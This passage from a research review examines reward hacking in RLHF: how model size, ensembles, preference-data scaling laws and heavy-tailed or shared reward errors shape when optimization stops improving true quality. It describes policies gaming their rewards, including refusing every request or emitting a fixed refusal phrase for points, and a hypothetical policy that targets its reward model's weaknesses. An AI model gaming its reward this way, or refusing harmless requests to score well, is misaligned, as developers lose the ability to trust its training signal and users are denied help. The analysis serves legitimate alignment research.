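In this experiment, the better reward cut hacking by 17 percentage points for the 2B policy but by only 6 for the 32B policy. Much of that difference arose because the larger policies had less hacking to begin with. As a share of the original hacking, the reduction was smaller for the two larger policies than for the two smaller ones, but it did not fall steadily with size.

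The outcome-only reward may explain why hacking fell. On a risky request, refusing earned 3 points and answering lost 3. On a harmless request, refusing lost 1.5 points and answering earned 1.5. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the model's estimated probability that a request is risky exceeds one-third. A model that can't distinguish risky requests from harmless ones will refuse many harmless ones. A larger model that recognizes a harmless image earns more by answering. Yao and colleagues didn't test how well each model recognized risk, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

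The effect of size also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, responses earned 5 points for using one exact refusal phrase, whatever the request. Between 2B and 8B parameters, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO, but stayed at 67% to 68% with RLOO and at 48% to 53% with GRPO.

The opposite trends in the two studies may come from how much skill each exploit needed. Only larger networks found the strategy of blocking the ramp, while any language model can easily refuse everything, and answering well is harder. A learned reward model could have weaknesses of both kinds. A preference for long answers is easy to exploit, and the smaller policies in the DPO experiments relied more on length. A reward model that accepts convincing but false explanations might be safer with a policy that can't write them. Enlarging the policy could therefore reduce one kind of overoptimization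 while increasing the other.

Neither study can show how large these effects would be with a learned reward model. A learned reward model becomes less reliable on unfamiliar answers, while a handwritten rule applies the same way to every answer and its fault is what it leaves out. The networks that Pan and colleagues trained also didn't start from a pretrained language model, so their size may have determined whether they could find an exploit at all. The abrupt changes in those networks are still a reason for caution about the 2022 result, because comparing 1.2B and 6B policies can't rule out a threshold at a larger size.

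### Ensembles and joint growth

None of this evidence shows how a larger policy affects an ensemble. Coste and colleagues used a 1.4B policy in every run. Eisenstein and colleagues used one policy for summaries and another for dialogue, so the policy changed only when the task and the preference data changed too.

Comparing separate studies does not help much either, because they differed in much besides policy size. Ensembles did worse with the 7B policy in the study of behavior-supported regularization than with Coste and colleagues' 1.4B policy, but they also did badly with Wang and colleagues' 0.5B policy.

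A larger policy could make an ensemble less effective by finding more of the errors that all its members share, or more effective by writing more answers that they all score correctly. Researchers could distinguish these effects by tracking disagreement among the members as well as the gold score. If the proxy–gold gap widened with policy size while disagreement stayed low, shared errors would be the likely cause.

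There is also little evidence on enlarging the policy and a separate reward model together, as a developer might do after moving to a larger pretrained model. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 project by Yuntao Bai and colleagues that did so, but they cite it because its proxy scores, like their own, grew roughly in proportion to d, which does not show when true quality peaked. Raychev and colleagues tested a policy and judge of the same size only at 4B, so their results don't show what happens as both grow. The DPO experiments enlarged both together, but only because a single network served as both.

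The direct comparisons of different policy sizes optimized against a learned, separate reward model therefore stop at 8 billion parameters. They all used one reward model at a time, and only Gao and colleagues measured the KL divergence at the peak reliably enough to compare it between policies.

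## Whether the trends are smooth enough to extrapolate

The largest models in use are far bigger than the policies and reward models in most of these experiments, so a developer who wants to apply the results has to extrapolate. The closest-fitting recent trend concerns the amount of preference data, not the size of a model. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed that the gain in gold score a policy can reach grows in proportion to

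√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy reward model and K is the KL divergence, in nats, that the policy may use. Under this law, more optimization stops helping once K passes log M, and more data stops helping once log M passes K.

### Where the square root comes from

The law comes from a simplified selection problem. Imagine a large pool of possible answers whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the pool suitable. The policy learns the results of M comparisons between answers in the pool, then picks a suitable answer. Its gain is the average gold score of its choices minus the average of the pool. Aouad and colleagues prove that

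gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

One argument limits the gain by K:

1. The starting policy knows nothing about the scores, so the scores of its answers follow the normal distribution.
2. A standard inequality from information theory limits how far K nats can raise an average. For any positive number t, it gives t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.
3. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which leaves gain ≤ σ√(2K).

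Two nats therefore allow a gain of at most 2σ, and eight nats allow at most 4σ.

A separate argument limits the gain by M:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt.
2. Because the scores are independent, the comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer. Choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
3. The policy therefore can't do better than someone who knows the exact scores of all the compared answers and picks the best suitable one.
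4. The same kind of calculation, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, shows that even this person gains at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average.

The team also describes a data set that comes close to this limit. It consists of every pairwise comparison among about √(2M) answers, which reveals their full ranking. Because log √M is half of log M, the gain this data set guarantees is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of about √2 when M is large. The theory therefore determines how the gain grows, but not its exact size.

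√log M grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it another 40% would take about 63 billion comparisons.

Two features of the selection problem limit what it can explain. First, comparing two answers in the model gives no information about a third, whereas a real reward model is useful because it learns features that carry over to new answers. The share p stands in for this ability to generalize, but the team did not measure it. Second, the model assumes that the proxy makes the best possible use of the comparisons, so optimizing past the useful limit wastes effort without lowering the gold score. The law describes how high the peak can be, but a developer can't use it to estimate the loss from overshooting.

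### How well the data law fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model built on Llama 3.3 and proxies built on Qwen3. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the team paired the answers into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score it reached.

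For each proxy size, a straight line in √log M was fitted to ten of these peaks. With noiseless labels, R², the share of the variation the line explains, was 0.992 for the 0.6B proxy, 0.989 for the 1.7B proxy and 0.972 for the 4B proxy. Lines in √M and in M fitted the 0.6B results much worse, with R² of 0.803 and 0.571.

A line in log M comes closer to matching the fit of √log M. It had an R² of 0.990 for the 0.6B proxy with noiseless labels, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than √log M (0.954 against 0.951). Neither difference was statistically significant. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √log M fit significantly better.

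The √log M and log M curves are hard to tell apart because they almost coincide over the tested range. If they meet at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, the gap between those points is never more than about 4% of the total rise. The curves separate outside that range, and by 30 million comparisons the √log M curve has risen by a further 59% of that total and the log M curve by a further 74%.

The team also added comparisons by adding prompts, so the smallest data set covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons, and a developer who collected more labels on the same prompts might gain less.

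The experiment closely tested only the part of the law about data. Best-of-8,192 has a divergence of about 8 nats, which limits the gain to 4σ however much data there is. For data to remain the tighter limit at 300,000 comparisons, p would have to be below about 0.5%. That is possible, but without a measurement of p, the experiment can't confirm the predicted switch from one limit to the other.

The team trained no policy for these results. Besides best-of-n, they used a method that gives more weight to those of the same 8,192 answers with higher proxy scores. This imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and √log M again fitted well. But both methods can only use answers the starting policy wrote, while PPO can move a policy toward answers it would almost never have written before.

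The team also gave no law for reward-model size. They fitted each proxy size separately and did not relate the three lines to the number of parameters.

### What each kind of trend can predict

The word "smooth" covers trends with very different support.

| Trend | Tested range | Did it predict new results? |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score against KL divergence, best-of-n (Gao and colleagues) | Up to 10 nats | Yes, from 6 to 10 nats |
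| Curve coefficients against reward-model size (Gao and colleagues) | 3M to 3B | Not tested |
| Peak gold score against comparisons (Aouad and colleagues) | 600 to 300,000 | Not tested |
| Elo against judge and policy size (Raychev and colleagues) | Judges of 0.6B to 14B, policies of 0.6B to 8B | Not tested |
| Ensemble gains against reward-model size (Coste and colleagues; Eisenstein and colleagues) | Three sizes in each study | No fitted trend |

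Only the curve in KL divergence supports a forecast, and that forecast is limited to how the gold score will change with somewhat more best-of-n sampling against a reward model that researchers have already tested. A developer choosing a reward model needs to predict how a larger one would behave. Researchers could test whether the coefficient trend allows this by fitting the trend to proxies of up to 300 million parameters and predicting the whole curve for a 3-billion-parameter proxy before running the experiment.

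A good fit to existing results does not replace that test. The log-linear fit by Raychev and colleagues was close overall, but its typical error was 51 Elo, more than a third of the 136 Elo associated with doubling an answer-only judge. They present the fit as a summary of their runs, not a prediction. For ensembles, even the direction of the trend is unclear.

The coefficient trend from 2022 must also break down eventually, because even a trend that fits well over a thousandfold range of sizes can give absurd predictions beyond it. Under PPO, β falls by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in reward-model size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1 and β falls from 0.40 at 3 million parameters to 0.25 at 3 billion. Under the PPO formula, the 3B model's gold score would then peak at about 400 nats. If the trend continued to 1 trillion parameters, β would be about 0.12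 and the peak would lie beyond a million nats. At 300 trillion parameters, β would be zero and the gold score would never fall.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A trend fitted to ordinary errors can also fail because of rare, very large ones. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the starting policy's proxy rewards have a heavy tail and a finite average, then for any target reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

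The proof moves a small amount of probability to answers with enormous rewards. In the table, the chance that a reward exceeds t is 1/t³ for the heavy tail and e⁻ᵗ for the exponential tail. In every row, the new policy makes answers with rewards above t common enough to raise the average reward by 15.

| Tail | t | Chance of exceeding t at the start | Chance under the new policy | KL divergence (nats) |
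|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| Heavy | 100,000 | 1 in a million billion | 0.01% | 0.0024 |
| Exponential | 1,000 | e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1.5% | 15 |
| Exponential | 100,000 | e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.015% | 15 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows, because the extreme answers are not rare enough for the change to produce a large divergence. With the exponential tail, it stays near 15 nats. In the second row, only one answer in 10,000 has an extreme reward, so the policy is almost as useful as before even though its average reward has risen by 15.

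The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. A developer can also rule them out by limiting the reward to a fixed range, though the reward will then be too low for any answers that are far better than the limit allows.

Tests of reward models have been fairly reassuring. *Catastrophic Goodhart* examined a 1.4-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The 7B model's scores for 16,000 passages written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found little to exploit. A policy that used the best sequences found 1% of the time would diverge by about 13 nats but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

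Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them, for example by raising each reward to the eighth power while keeping its sign. With these rewards, the relationship between the proxy score and the score from a stronger reward model was unstable under a KL penalty. It was smoother under a penalty that is more severe for large increases in an answer's probability.

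Their theory also shows why the tails of the reward distribution matter for extrapolation. The highest of n rewards grows at most as (log n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. For normal tails θ is 2, so the bound grows as the square root of log n. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 doubles log n, which raises the bound by about 41% when θ is 2 but quadruples it when θ is 0.5. A square-root law that fits a light-tailed reward model may therefore fail for one with heavier tails.

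A best-of-n trend can look normal even for a reward model that would be unsafe to use in training. For example, raising rewards to the eighth power while keeping their signs doesn't change their order, so best-of-n would select the same answers. But PPO responds to the size of each reward and could behave very differently.

### Curves that turn after the data end

Optimization can make answers worse even if a reward model's errors are not heavy-tailed. If the errors were light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, more optimization would keep improving the answers, but Gao and colleagues measured declines with every proxy they analyzed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that errors depend on quality, so that the answers a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad.

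This can happen with normally distributed errors. Suppose good answers have a true score of 1 and bad ones −1, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 3 for bad ones. To get a proxy score of 10, a good answer needs an error of nine standard deviations, while a bad one needs an error of about 3.7. Almost every answer with a score that high will be bad, even if good answers usually score higher.

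*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) proves a general version of this result for best-of-n. When errors vary most among poor answers, optimization can end up worse than picking an answer at random, even if every error is normally distributed. When errors are independent of quality and true scores have an upper limit, the selected answer keeps improving if errors are normal, levels off if they have an exponential tail, and eventually falls back to the starting policy's average if the tail is heavier.

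A forecast can miss the fall because it can begin after the last measurement. Suppose a reward model is accurate except on the highest-scoring 1 in 10,000 answers. With 100 samples, best-of-n picks one of those answers about 1% of the time, so the flaw barely affects the average score. With 10,000 samples, it picks one 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite set of answers can guarantee that a rising curve will keep rising beyond the size of that set.

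Their simulations included this situation, using errors from Student's t-distribution, whose tails become lighter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom increases. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality peaked and then fell within 512 samples. With 30, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. It would take more than 10³² samples, which nobody could draw, for quality to fall back toward the average as far as it had with 2.5 degrees of freedom at 512 samples. A guarantee may be impossible, but some of the declines it would have to rule out have no practical importance.

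Declines were rare on real answers with a checkable result. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on public sets of mathematics, science, general-knowledge, programming and instruction-following tasks, with 32 answers per prompt, and all the failures were in programming. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, four reward models showed no clear decline when given both the question and the answer. One of them did show a decline when given only the answer, with accuracy peaking at 4 samples and ending 6 percentage points lower at 256.

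These tests used little optimization, since 256 samples correspond to about 4.5 nats. They suggest that, instead of extrapolating, a developer can label some answers, check whether the top-scoring ones are really better than average, set a limit on the number of samples, and confirm on separate prompts that the limit helps. The result applies only up to the number of samples tested, but it doesn't depend on a fitted curve.

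A policy that can look for weaknesses in its reward model would differ more from the policies tested so far. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain exploit once in a million answers. Best-of-1,000 then has only a 0.1% chance of finding it, so an experiment at that scale will probably miss it. A policy that could infer what the reward model overrates might write the exploit often from the start, and the decline in true reward would come after far fewer samples. Gao and colleagues mention that such policies might cause abrupt changes that break the trends. Smooth trends in data from weaker policies can't show when such a change would happen.

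### What a learned gold model can't show

Errors that the gold and proxy models share are a particular problem for extrapolation because they may grow with optimization. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy's gold score has risen by 2.0 at 20 nats, and 0.8 of that comes from an error both models make. The true gain is 1.2. If the gold score has risen by 2.2 at 50 nats but the shared error accounts for 1.5 of that, the true gain has fallen to 0.7, even though a researcher would see a smooth gold-score curve that is still rising.

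Gao and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to real settings if reward models' errors are substantially correlated. The gold and proxy models in their study resemble each other, as do those in the experiments by Raychev and colleagues, so a trend over reward-model size could look steeper than it is.

The gold model and proxies in the data-law experiment should share fewer errors, because they came from different companies' model families. But both families learned from large amounts of human writing and could still overvalue the same things, such as length or a confident tone.

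The labels behind the gold judge for creative writing are also open to question because they came from Reddit votes rather than direct comparisons of the two stories in each pair. Raychev and colleagues used the same 1,000 pairs to validate both the gold judge and the proxies, and took the prompts for evaluating the policies from those pairs, so these checks are not independent.

Checking answers automatically avoids the need for a learned gold model, but it works only for tasks with a correct result. For other tasks, the best evidence comes from human raters, and little of that evidence covers model size. The early human measurements by Stiennon and colleagues contain no trend over model size. Aouad and colleagues list testing the data law with human preferences as a next step.

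The image study by Wu and colleagues has human ratings for five reward-model sizes, from 1 to 26 billion parameters. The ratings of both generators rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of reward-model size, with an R² of about 0.96 for Seedream-3.0 and 0.84 for FLUX.1-dev. But each doubling of the reward model adds about 2.3 points for Seedream-3.0 and only about 0.5 for FLUX.1-dev. So even when human ratings show a fairly smooth trend, the slope for one policy can be a poor predictor of the slope for another.

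A similar test for language models would be expensive but possible. Measuring a win rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 human comparisons, so comparing five reward-model sizes at ten points in training would take about 20,000. That is roughly the number of story pairs used to train the creative-writing gold judge. Detecting small differences or repeating the training with several seeds would take more.

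### From tested sizes to current ones

The judges in the creative-writing experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and the policies at most 8 billion. Mistral AI's Mistral Large 4, from October 2026, has about 1 trillion, roughly 71 times as many as the largest judge and 125 times as many as the largest policy. NVIDIA's study narrowed the gap with a 72-billion-parameter reward model but did not fit a trend.

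These experiments can support very different forecasts, depending on which results a developer extrapolates. A judge with 1 trillion parameters is about six doublings larger than one with 14 billion. At the fitted slope for answer-only judges, 136 Elo per doubling, a policy trained with the trillion-parameter judge would gain about 840 Elo. At the average slope between the 4B and 14B judges, about 90 Elo per doubling, it would gain about 550. With reasoning judges, the last increase in judge size, from 8B to 14B, slightly lowered the policy's rating.

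Parameter counts also become harder to compare at this scale. Many very large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, while the models in the fitted trends use all of them. It is unclear whether a formula based on reward-model size should use the total parameter count or the number used per token.

Developers have also changed how they use reward models. Google's Gemma 3 (2025) used learned reward models as one of several sources of reward. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade (2025), which aimed mainly to improve reasoning, also included training against a learned reward model. Learned scores remain useful for qualities such as helpfulness and style, which a program can't easily check. Rubrics make the criteria explicit, but a language model usually still has to judge whether an answer meets them, so the same kinds of error can occur.

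Adding an automatic check to a learned reward might stop a policy from drifting toward answers that the reward model overrates, or the policy might satisfy the check and exploit the reward model on whatever the check doesn't cover. The fitted trends come from policies optimized against one learned reward at a time, so we can't use them to predict where the peak would lie when several rewards act together.
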